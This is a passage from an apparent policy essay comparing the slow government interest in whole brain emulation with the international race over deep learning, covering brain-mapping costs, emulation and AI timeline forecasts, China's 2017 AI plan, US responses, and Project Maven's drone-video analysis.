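All three exist, but nobody has yet used them together to map a mammal's brain at that price. Proofreading made up at least 95% of Wellcome's total, so reaching the new figure depends mainly on removing most of the human labour. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of reconstructing a neuron at $16,500 for the original worm map and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, the bottom of Wellcome's range. Schons's total works out at only about $1.40 per neuron, a further 70-fold fall, and mouse neurons are larger and more tangled than those of a young fish. A mouse brain has a volume of roughly 500 cubic millimetres, so a single pass by PATHFINDER at its stated rate would take about seven million hours. That is manageable as computer time spread over many machines, but it would be expensive if a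 person had to supervise every hour.

In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched BRAIN CONNECTS, a set of projects to develop ways of mapping entire mammalian brains, with about $150 million in funding over five years. One project aims to map a region that makes up 2–3% of a mouse brain. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* lists the programme among the initiative's priorities.

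Wellcome estimated that even the cheapest version of the map would cost over $400 million a year for 17 years, about as much as the whole BRAIN Initiative received in 2026. Schons estimates $20 million a year for five years, less than a twentieth of that budget. Dozens of governments could afford the lower price, but it would not give them a reason to hurry. None has announced a crash programme to map a mouse brain since the estimates fell.

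### Whether governments reacted

The BRAIN Initiative's budget grew to a peak of $680 million in 2023, then fell by more than half in two years. Congress sets a base amount each year for the ten NIH institutes that run the programme. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 added a supplement, with the amount for each year up to 2026 fixed in advance. The figures below up to 2025 are from the NIH BRAIN Initiative, and the 2026 total is from the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). American budget years start in October of the previous calendar year.

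| Budget year | Base ($ million) | Cures Act ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

The totals follow a schedule that Congress wrote eight years before the fly connectome appeared. The base better reflects what politicians thought at the time. Congress halved it in 2023, when the supplement was at its largest, and did not restore it when the supplement shrank. President Biden and a Senate report both backed $680 million for 2024, The Transmitter reported, but the final budget left the base unchanged. NIH continued existing grants and cancelled several new ones. Cory Miller, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, said it felt like "tripping just before home base", in The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists reeling from past cuts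 advocate for more BRAIN Initiative funding*.

The scientific milestones had no visible effect on funding. Five months after the fly connectome appeared, Congress passed a 2025 budget in which the base stayed the same and the total fell by a fifth. The MICrONS results came out the following month. The total rose by a third for 2026, but The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in bad NIH funding bill* attributes the increase mainly to the supplement, which was already due to rise by $104 million. Congress itself added about $4 million.

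A weak budget for brain mapping could reflect the turmoil across NIH more than any view of brain mapping itself. In 2025 NIH awarded 37% fewer neuroscience grants than the year before, partly because it had begun paying for some grants several years at a time. Even so, governments usually protect programmes they regard as part of a contest with a rival. In the same years the US government was tightening its controls on the sale of AI chips to China.

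The supplement has now run out. In the spring of 2026, 150 organisations wrote to Congress asking for $468 million for the 2027 budget year, which would restore the base to its 2022 level. In The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*, Jennifer French, board chair of the coalition behind the letter, argued, as Obama had in 2013, that current research leads to future treatments. The House of Representatives' bill does not replace the supplement, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' summary, *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies*, although it would give NIH's neurological institute, one of the ten that share the programme, an extra $62 million. Congress has not settled the matter. Temporary funding runs until 11 December 2026, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and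 Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

The programme continues on a modest scale. On 31 August 2026, three days before the male fly map came out, NIH gave teams of three to six investigators 38 days to apply for about $1 million a year to study brain circuits. "A month is crazy," one former grant holder said in The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026). The deadline was short because of paperwork, not foreign competition.

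## Forecasts of when emulation would arrive, set beside forecasts for AI

The idea that emulation's arrival date kept receding until officials stopped listening rests mainly on Henry Markram. His target for a simulated human brain slipped from 2019 to 2023. One more such promise came at a workshop in Oxfordshire in May 2023, where Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain preservation company, discussed uploading a human brain within five years. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), McIntyre thought a scan of every synapse would take less than a year and cost under $100 million. Schons estimates that the first human wiring diagram would cost about $100 billion, a thousand times as much.

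Markram and McIntyre both ran projects that stood to benefit from forecasts that emulation would arrive soon. People who tried to calculate when it would arrive got much later dates, and Foresight Institute notes that people who discussed emulation in the past generally assumed it was a long way off.

### The hardware dates of 2008

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a computer that could run a human emulation at normal speed would become affordable. Their estimates depended on how much detail the emulation needed and how fast computing got cheaper. They assumed that the processing power a dollar could buy would grow tenfold every 6.4 years in the cautious case and every 3.7 years in the optimistic one.

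| What the model must include | $1 million budget, cautious | $1 million, optimistic | $1 billion, cautious | $1 billion, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks of firing neurons | 2042 | 2019 | 2023 | 2008 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 2068 | 2033 | 2049 | 2022 |
| Chemicals within each neuron | 2087 | 2044 | 2068 | 2033 |
| Every single molecule | 2201 | 2111 | 2182 | 2100 |

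Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if modeling the brain's electrical activity provides enough detail. The dates range from 2008 to 2201, mostly because the level of detail required is still unknown.

The top row can be checked against Schons's estimate that a human-scale model with the simplest neurons needs about 20,000 graphics processors. On a budget of $1 million, each processor could cost at most $50, so the optimistic date of 2019 was far too early. On a budget of $1 billion, each could cost up to $50,000. Leading AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so the cautious date of 2023 was about right. However, Schons expects such a machine to run slowly because the processors would spend most of their time moving data. Both dates are for hardware only, and reading them as dates for emulation would wrongly suggest that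 emulation is behind schedule.

### Sandberg's model of 2014

A fast enough computer is no use without a scan of a brain and the knowledge to turn that scan into a working model. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, therefore treated the arrival date as the latest of three dates:

T(emulation) = max[T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience)]

All three are unknown, so the model picks each one at random from a range that Sandberg considered plausible, takes the latest, and repeats the process 100,000 times. The share of runs that reach emulation by a given year is an estimate of the probability that emulation will arrive by then.

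To get the hardware date, each run first picks a level of detail, usually close to the electrical activity of neurons, which determines C, the processing power required. It then picks a budget B between $1 million and $1 billion, with $1–10 million as likely as $100 million–$1 billion. Finally, it picks a curve M(t) for the processing power that a dollar buys in year t. The hardware date is the first year when M(t) × B reaches C. The curves follow the historical growth in computing power and then level off, because Sandberg assumed that physical limits would eventually stop computing from getting cheaper.

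The other two dates depend on when someone starts serious work on scanning whole brains. The model starts that work at a random point in the 30 years after 2014. Scanning then takes around ten years, with a standard deviation of ten. Sandberg chose this figure by comparison with the Human Genome Project. He thought the neuroscience, which involves learning to turn a scan into a running model, was the hardest part to estimate, and gave it a standard deviation of 30 years.

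Among the runs that reached emulation, the median arrival date was 2064. A quarter reached it before 2053 and a quarter after 2080, and the chance of arrival before 2040 was only 2.4%. Hardware was the last to arrive in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

Sandberg also ran the model with an older set of computing data, compiled by the economist William Nordhaus, and with curves that never level off.

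| Computing assumption | Median | Middle half of dates | Runs where hardware is never good enough | Most often last to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, levelling off | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | Hardware (56%) |
| Nordhaus data, levelling off | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | Neuroscience (51%) |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None | Hardware |

The first version of the paper used the Nordhaus data, and the economist Robin Hanson reviewed it on his blog, Overcoming Bias. His main complaint was that he found it hard to believe computing would soon stop getting cheaper for good, especially at a price far above that of a biological brain. He also pointed out that if the money available for a project never grows, the economy has presumably stopped growing too. One commenter defended Sandberg, arguing that calculating how a protein behaves is much harder than using the protein,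 so brains could remain cheaper than emulations even if computers found some other way to do the same work.

Hanson's objection matters more for whether emulation ever arrives than for how soon, since half the runs with the Nordhaus data never reached it. Under steady exponential growth, every run reaches emulation eventually, but the median date is later, at 2115, because the fitted curve follows the slow long-term trend in computing and misses the faster progress after 2000. A steeper curve would make the date earlier again. The choice of curve fitted to past computer prices can therefore move the forecast by half a century. Sandberg acknowledged this and described the model as mostly a way of combining his own guesses.

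### Did the careful forecasts recede?

In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) considered whether emulation would arrive by 2063 and judged the most likely scenario to be one in which it did. Their two biggest uncertainties were whether scientists could develop tiny probes to record from living brains and whether the culture around emulation would become cooperative or competitive. They thought moderate cooperation more likely.

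*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a much later date from a 2024 survey of neuroscientists. Memory researchers and people who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference estimated when someone would first emulate a worm, a mouse and a human. Their median answers were 2045, 2065 and 2125. For a human, the median answers were 2075 for a 10% chance and 2200 for a 90% chance. The survey received 312 responses, from about 12% of the memory researchers contacted and 7% of the conference group. Respondents had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125, so the human date is very approximate.

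Schons is more optimistic, forecasting the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The human forecast depends on first succeeding with a smaller brain, and it could be 20 to 50 years too early, with a cost estimate ten times too low. The lower end of the cost range also assumes that equipment gets cheaper, because the wiring diagram alone would exceed that amount at present prices.

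| Year made | Source | Basis | Date for a human brain | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Promises** | | | | |
| 2009 | Markram | Own project | 2019 | 10 |
| 2013 | Markram | Own project | 2023 | 10 |
| 2023 | McIntyre | Workshop talk | 2028 | 5 |
| **Forecasts** | | | | |
| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom | Hardware trends | Before 2050 | About 40 |
| 2013 | Eth and colleagues | Review of the technologies needed | By 2063 | 50 |
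| 2014 | Sandberg | Model | 2064 | 50 |
| 2024 | Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Survey | 2125 | About 100 |
| 2026 | Schons | Trends and interviews | Late 2040s | Just over 20 |

Over four years, Markram's predicted date moved four years later. The forecasts as a whole show no such pattern, and the most recent gives one of the earliest dates. They differ mostly because different people were answering different questions. Schons means a generic human brain, whereas the survey described a copy that behaves just like the particular brain it came from, which is harder to build.

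Asking the same people the same question twice would be a better test, but nobody has repeated the survey. Sandberg did publish two dates, before 2050 and then 2064, but the first covered only hardware. Schons moved in the opposite direction, thinking in 2023 that emulating a brain was absurd but changing this view after new methods made brain mapping look much cheaper.

Forecasts have slipped most clearly for small animals. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately, and calculated that computers of the time could already run a honeybee's brain in considerable detail. Eighteen years later nobody has fully emulated a worm, and the neuroscientists' median forecast is that it will take another 19 years.

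*Will We Hit a Wall?* (Alstott, 2014) argued that most forecasts considered only some of the technologies emulation needs, and that the neglected ones could delay emulation. Recording from living brains has turned out to be one of these, and is the reason for the delay. Sandberg's model has no separate date for it, and the 2008 roadmap predicted that computing power and funding for scanning would be the main constraints. Schons doesn't expect scientists to be able to record every neuron in a mammal's brain any time soon.

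Forecasts put human brain emulation far off from the start. A careful estimate in 2014 would have been about 50 years, well beyond any government's planning. That could explain why states did not race to develop it, even if no forecasts had been missed, as long as AI looked much closer at the time.

### How the AI forecasts shortened

Forecasters have been pushing back their dates for AI for longer than they have for emulation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND that AI models largely drafted under human direction, cites an analysis of old predictions. That analysis, which drew on few predictions, found that forecasters tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they were asked.

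Surveys of AI researchers also changed little at first. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and the median answer was about 2061. In a similar survey in 2022, the median was 2060. ChatGPT came out that November, and in the next survey, in 2023, the median was 2047. Sarma and colleagues report an even larger shift on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, though Metaculus uses a less demanding definition of human-level AI.

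Some individual forecasters changed their estimates even more. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra gave a median estimate of about 2050 for when developers would be able to afford to train an AI system, using the human brain's processing power as one yardstick. In November 2026 Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the current acceleration compounded.

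| Year made | Source | What is forecast | Median or central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Survey of AI researchers | Machines outperform people at every task | About 2061 |
| 2020 | Metaculus | Human-level AI, less demanding definition | About 2070 |
| 2020 | Cotra | AI that transforms the economy | About 2050 |
| 2022 | Survey of AI researchers | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 |
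| 2023 | Survey of AI researchers | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Early 2026 | Metaculus | Human-level AI, less demanding definition | About 2033 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | 2027 |

The last row comes from the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's forecasts did not get shorter each time. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, AI would take over AI research between late 2027 and mid-2029, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expected further delays from slower growth in computing and staff. In the spring, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully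 automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts only slightly.

The large change in forecasts came in November, after the AI evaluator METR investigated the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had raised the pace by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4%. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.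 Others shortened their forecasts too, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also found many sceptics.

All these dates depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, the median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The shift towards earlier dates is still clear, because it appears when people answer the same question again.

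Most of this change came after governments had begun to compete. In the mid-2010s AI researchers expected machines to surpass people around 2061, and Sandberg's model put emulation at 2064. An official who compared the two dates would have had no reason to prefer AI for being closer. Few officials can have made that comparison. Some had probably heard earlier dates from AI enthusiasts, but Markram was also promising a simulated brain by 2023. Expected arrival dates alone therefore can't explain why states started to race over deep learning and not emulation. Shorter forecasts may help explain why the competition grew more intense after 2022.

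### Why emulation could still arrive suddenly

Emulation could arrive suddenly even if the median date of 2064 is right. But if hardware is the last of the three requirements to be met, there will be plenty of warning, because researchers will already have working emulations of smaller animals, and anyone will be able to estimate from computer prices when emulating a human brain will become affordable.

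If neuroscience comes last instead, scanners and computers will already be good enough, but nobody will know how to turn a scan into a working model. Sandberg pointed out that a breakthrough could then come suddenly, perhaps after so long without apparent progress that most people no longer thought the field worth watching. Computers would have kept improving in the meantime, so the first successful project might be able to run a great many emulations at once.

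The model measures this by the number of emulations $1 million would pay for when the first one arrives. If hardware is the last technology to be ready, the number is at most one. If scanning or neuroscience is last, it could be billions in the more extreme runs, where brains are unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes late. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take those runs. Far smaller numbers could still matter to a rival state. He wrote that the chance of emulation could go from negligible to "geopolitically relevant" within a few decades.

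The field now looks more like this second case than it did in 2014. Even for the worm, researchers have enough computing power but don't know the rules its neurons follow. The scanners aren't ready either. The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. Because the scan destroys the brain, a careful team would want to scan and emulate at least one mouse first, to check whether its scans miss anything essential.

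These physical steps would limit the speed of emulation even if AI solved the scientific problems. The essay forecasts human-level AI probably within five to ten years, and emulation roughly a year or more after that. Six months would be very optimistic. Schons is more doubtful that AI will help so much, because work on brain tissue involves dozens of steps that must happen in order, at speeds set by chemistry. On either view, a government that ignored the field would probably still get some warning, because a rival would have to build a very large laboratory. That warning might be only a year or two. An emulated worm or fly that learns as the living animal does would be an earlier sign.

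## AlphaGo and China's national AI plan of 2017

In the mid-2010s AI researchers expected human-level AI at about the same time as Sandberg's model predicted brain emulation, but companies were already using deep learning. Their interest grew quickly after a 2012 contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. With five guesses per picture, a neural network from the University of Toronto missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, while the best program of the older kind missed it about 26% of the time. By February 2016 Google had cut the error to 3.08%, compared with 5.1% for a person who took the same test.

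### What companies were already getting from it

Google put neural networks into the speech recognition on Android phones in 2012. In 2015 its FaceNet program was 99.63% accurate at telling whether two photographs showed the same person, compared with about 97.5% for people. That October Google told Bloomberg that a learning system called RankBrain had become the third most important of the hundreds of signals used to order its search results. Baidu, China's largest search company, used deep learning to choose which advertisements to show. In July 2016 Google's AI company DeepMind announced that neural networks had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40%.

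Deep learning's total earnings are hard to estimate because companies seldom reported them separately. If a better program picks an advertisement that more people click, the accounts show the money as advertising revenue. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Ding (2018) cites a market research firm's estimate that China's whole AI industry had an output of 10 billion yuan in 2016, or about $1.5 billion. The industry was small for a country of China's size, but it was growing fast. More Chinese AI companies started up between 2014 and 2016 than in all the years before.

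Some founders of Chinese technology companies held political positions that let them ask the state for help with AI. Beijing Review's *China Expects Greater AI Support* (2016) describes proposals made during the annual session of China's parliament that March. Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the speech technology company iFlytek and a deputy in the parliament, proposed national AI laboratories and pilot zones. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive and a member of the advisory body that meets at the same time, asked for rules on driverless cars and a "top-down development plan". The article appeared on 9 March, the day the computer program AlphaGo first beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players.

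### Two Go matches

Go is a board game, popular in China, Japan and South Korea, in which two players place black and white stones on a grid and try to surround territory. The game has far too many possible sequences of moves for a computer to check them all. DeepMind's program, AlphaGo, used two neural networks to decide which sequences to explore. One, trained on the games of strong human players, proposed promising moves, and the other estimated the chance of winning from a given position. AlphaGo also improved by playing against itself.

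In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion, by four games to one. More than 280 million people in China watched, according to the investor Kai-Fu Lee, writing for the Asia Society. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, in three straight games at Wuzhen, near Shanghai. The Chinese government banned live coverage of this match, which Ding suggests may have been to spare national pride.

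The State Council, China's cabinet, published its national AI plan eight weeks later. Quartz reported at the time that two professors who had advised the government on AI told *The New York Times* the Go defeats had played a part. They compared the effect to Sputnik's, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 drew the United States into the space race. Kai-Fu Lee makes the same comparison, but mainly to describe the effect on entrepreneurs around his Beijing office.

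There are reasons for caution about the Sputnik story. The newspaper did not name the professors, and Lee ran a fund that invested in AI. Li Keqiang, the Chinese premier, showed no public alarm. At a press conference the day after the Lee Sedol match, covered in the South China Morning Post's *We’ll stabilise China’s economy*, Li said the game's popularity showed how much the Chinese, Japanese and Koreans had in common, and suggested the three countries cooperate on technology. Officials may have spoken quite differently in private. Military thinkers did take the match seriously, and held a workshop the following month on what it meant for command decisions.

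### A study that began before the match

Ding argues that the 2017 plan formalized work already under way rather than starting Chinese AI policy. The best evidence is *交叉汇聚推动人工智能创新发展* (Wu, 2019), lecture slides by a Zhejiang University computer scientist who was involved in the work. The slides trace the plan to July 2015, when three senior engineers discussed what they called "AI 2.0". The Chinese Academy of Engineering approved a study of the subject that December, a month before DeepMind announced AlphaGo's first win over a professional player.

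| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | Engineers discuss "AI 2.0"; State Council issues "Internet Plus" plan, which includes AI |
| November 2015 | Draft five-year plan includes AI devices and industrial robots |
| 21 December 2015 | Academy of Engineering approves its AI study |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| 22 March 2016 | The academy's study formally starts |
| May 2016 | Academy team proposes a national AI programme; planning agency issues a three-year AI plan |
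| 1 September 2016 | Expert committee meets to plan a strategy to 2030 |
| October 2016 | Obama administration publishes the first of three AI reports |
| February 2017 | AI joins China's list of science "megaprojects" |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| 20 July 2017 | State Council publishes the national plan |

The Ke Jie match came much too late to have prompted the plan, though it may have raised public enthusiasm. The Lee Sedol match is more likely to have done so. The academy's team held its opening meeting one week after the last game and came out of the meeting with a more ambitious task. According to Wu, a leader whom the slides do not identify advised that AI should "lay eggs along the way", a Chinese expression for producing useful results before reaching the final goal. Because of this advice, the team decided to send a proposal directly to the state. The central leadership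 had responded by 17 July.

Wu doesn't credit AlphaGo with any of this. As a participant, Wu has some reason to credit the academy's foresight rather than a foreign company's publicity, but the approval date is specific, and the draft five-year plan confirms that AI was on the government's agenda before the match. The match could still have made leaders more willing to listen, and how quickly the study became a proposal suggests that it did.

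Another theory is that China copied the United States. In *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (Foreign Policy, 2017), the American defence analysts Gregory Allen and Elsa Kania argued that Beijing had taken up the strategy in the Obama administration's reports. Ding finds the resemblance plausible but warns that Americans may be too quick to see their own ideas in China's plan. China had also begun work on its strategy before the American reports appeared. Fudan University's announcement *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (1 September 2016) records that the science ministry had already commissioned a strategy for leading in AI by 2030, and lists most of the research themes in the final plan. The American reports therefore did not give China the idea, though they may have influenced the wording and some of the policies.

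### What the State Council asked for

The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wrote that the major developed countries were treating it as a way to strengthen their competitiveness and security. It did not single out the United States. It also admitted weaknesses, including a lack of high-end chips and of major original results in theory. DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, published the English text as *Full Translation* (2017).

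The State Council set output targets for the "core" AI industry, by which officials seem to have meant general technologies such as chips, basic software and computer vision. Related industries included smart vehicles and robots.

| Year | Core AI industry (billion yuan) | Related industries (billion yuan) | Intended position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 150 | 1,000 | Level with the most advanced countries |
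| 2025 | 400 | 5,000 | World-leading in some areas |
| 2030 | 1,000 | 10,000 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation |

If the estimate of 10 billion yuan for 2016 used a similar definition, the core industry would have had to grow fifteenfold in four years, nearly doubling every year. After 2020, growth of a little over 20% a year would have been enough. The targets were less precise than they look. The translators later wrote in DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* that the drafters might admit the targets were "educated guesses".

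More of the plan deals with uses than with theory. Courts were to use AI to collect evidence, analyse cases and read documents. Police were to have software that analyses video and identifies people by their faces or bodies. Other agencies would use AI to track pollution, food safety and traffic, and the armed forces would use it to support command decisions. The State Council also wanted systems that could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", and expected them to play an irreplaceable role in keeping society stable.

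Some of this was already happening. By early 2018 police were deploying face recognition across China, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), an essay by two analysts of Chinese technology. Face recognition is a very limited form of AI, and police can use it without caring whether machines will ever think. This deployment and the advice about laying eggs both support the argument about intermediate products better than anything in the record of the Human Brain Project.

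The essay is sceptical about how much the state contributed, arguing mainly that the government was "riding a wave of private sector development". In November 2017 the science ministry named four companies to a national AI team and gave each a field it was already working in: driverless cars for Baidu, smart cities for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent and speech for iFlytek. Earlier national campaigns for big data and the internet of things had faded, and the essay suggests the AI campaign might too.

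*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), an analysis by the plan's translators, offers a more bureaucratic explanation. Triolo and Webster saw the influence of a science ministry that was losing power and hoped AI would keep it relevant. Creemers compared the text to a letter to Santa Claus and stressed domestic problems such as the cost of caring for an ageing population. Kania, the fourth translator, gave more weight to international competition and thought China might overtake the United States. These readings are compatible, since a ministry that wants a bigger role has reason to present its field as both useful at home and important to competition with other countries.

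### The place of the brain

The State Council made brain-inspired intelligence one of the plan's eight lines of basic theory, alongside subjects such as machine learning and quantum computing. It also called for chips and software modelled on how brains sense, learn and remember, none of which requires copying a brain. Brain-inspired intelligence appears only in the goals for 2030, not in those for 2020 or 2025, whereas the police and the courts could start with the tools they had.

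The government's list of megaprojects included brain science and brain-inspired research in July 2016, seven months before the government added AI. Chinese analysts also knew about Europe's Human Brain Project, which a 2017 book by researchers from Tencent and a government institute presented as a central part of Europe's AI strategy. Officials therefore knew about both fields when they chose to compete mainly over deep learning, and they expected more from it in the next few years.

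### The American response

The United States had published its own research strategy for AI in October 2016, but President Trump took office three months later and did little with it. The Chinese plan gave advocates of a stronger policy a new argument. In December 2017, Kania argued in *China Is On a Whole-of-Nation Push for AI* that the United States had to match the Chinese effort. Allen, in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, described the Lee Sedol match as the moment when China learned that it was behind in AI and that AI would decide future economic and military power. The Sputnik story was now useful in Washington as well as Beijing, because it made the Chinese effort look like the start of a space race that America could lose.

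In 2017, Creemers and colleagues noted that Chinese investment in Silicon Valley's AI companies was fuelling a debate about whether to widen the powers of the US committee that reviews foreign investments. Congress widened those powers in August 2018. The law applied to sensitive technology in general, but Congress passed it mainly because of worry about China.

*Executive Order 13859*, which Trump signed on 11 February 2019, was the first presidential order devoted to AI. It opens by claiming that the United States "is the world leader in AI research and development", and describes keeping that lead as vital to economic and national security. Trump told agencies to give AI priority in their research budgets but provided no new money. The order does not name China; its closest reference is an instruction to protect critical AI technology from "adversarial nations and strategic competitors",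 as summarized by GovLoop, a website for public officials.

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, had been executive chairman of Google's parent company during both AlphaGo matches. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States as the leader in AI within a decade. They called China's use of AI on its own population a chilling precedent. They wanted Congress to double non-military funding for AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and to keep American chip-making at least two generations ahead of China's.

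Two months earlier, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 had become law as part of the annual defence bill, creating a structure to coordinate federal AI research. The larger sums in the commission's report were still only proposals. Even so, American officials were now naming China as the rival, measuring their own spending against its progress and discussing how to slow it. No American official had done this over brain simulation in 2013, when most talk of a race came from journalists.

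### What started the competition

China's AI planning began before both the Lee Sedol match and the American reports, so neither can have been the original cause. Commercial success is a more likely cause. The "Internet Plus" plan of July 2015 already treated AI as something for internet companies to turn into services, and those companies were lobbying for more. But AI revenue was modest, so officials seem to have been responding to what the industry might become and to products they could see working.

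AlphaGo earned almost nothing, but the demonstration still influenced governments. The clearest case is South Korea, whose government announced about $860 million for AI research two days after Lee Sedol's last game against AlphaGo. In China, the match probably sped up a plan that would have come anyway. It helped that anyone could understand the result, including officials who could not have judged a scientific paper, and that people had the same kind of technology in their phones.

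For the United States, a rival's plan mattered most. American companies already led the industry, one of them owned AlphaGo, and the government had its own strategy, but officials in Washington felt little urgency until China's State Council announced its goal for 2030. Relations between the two countries were also getting worse, with a trade war from 2018, and AI would probably have become part of the dispute even without the plan.

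The State Council's targets were for industrial output, and Trump's order was about growth and security, so neither government needed to believe that human-level AI was close. A forecast of human-level AI in 2061 gave officials no reason to wait, because they expected to use or sell most of the AI developed before then.

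## Project Maven and the military use of unfinished AI

China's planners expected to use AI long before it matched a human mind, and the US Department of Defense was already working on that basis three months before China published its plan. On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up a team called Project Maven to bring deep learning into the war against Islamic State. In the founding memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work argued that the department needed AI to "maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". But the team's first task, helping to analyze drone video, had little to do with any rival's AI. American drones were recording far more video than people could watch.

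### More video than anyone could watch

In December 2017 the defence analyst Gregory Allen wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a single drone produced many terabytes of data a day, and that a team of analysts working around the clock got through only a fraction of it. Thousands of people did this work, and much of it was counting cars and people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. Nobody looked at most of the footage. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who directed Maven, said that hiring another 1,000 analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

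AI experts had advised the department to start with a narrow problem with plenty of data, where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous. Drone video seemed to fit. An object detector is a neural network that examines each frame, marks the regions that probably contain something it has learned to recognise, and labels each one. Software can then alert an analyst. Maven's team began with 38 classes of object. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the project, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*.

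None of Project Maven's six founding members was an AI expert, so they relied on companies and universities for the algorithms. People labelled more than 150,000 images by hand to train the first networks. The department's ordinary computers were practically useless for training, so the team had to build clusters of graphics processors from scratch. In early December, just over six months after the project received its funding, analysts in the Middle East began using the software on video from the ScanEagle, a small drone. Allen put the cost at about $70 million and noted that most defence programmes take years or decades to reach a battlefield.

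A few days into the trial, the first version identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60% of the time, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). Just over a week after the trial began, following a handful of software updates, accuracy had risen to around 80%.

### What a wrong answer costs

A detector with that record can still save a great deal of work. Suppose drones record 1,000 hours of video, of which 10 show something important. If a detector catches 80% of the important hours and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it picks out 8 useful hours and about 50 useless ones. Analysts who watch those 58 hours will see most of the important footage, whereas 58 hours chosen at random would include, on average, less than one important hour.

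The same detector would be a terrible way to choose bombing targets, because if a commander fired at everything it flagged, about six in every seven strikes would hit the wrong thing. Its value to an army therefore depends on a person having enough time to check the results, and doing so. In 2017 Cukor said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

Accuracy also depended on where the army was fighting. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of a 2026 book on Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, snow and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets caused errors. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images, so each new theatre of war required more labelling. In tests, Maven identified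 objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The software was still useful because it could go through footage that no analyst would have reached.

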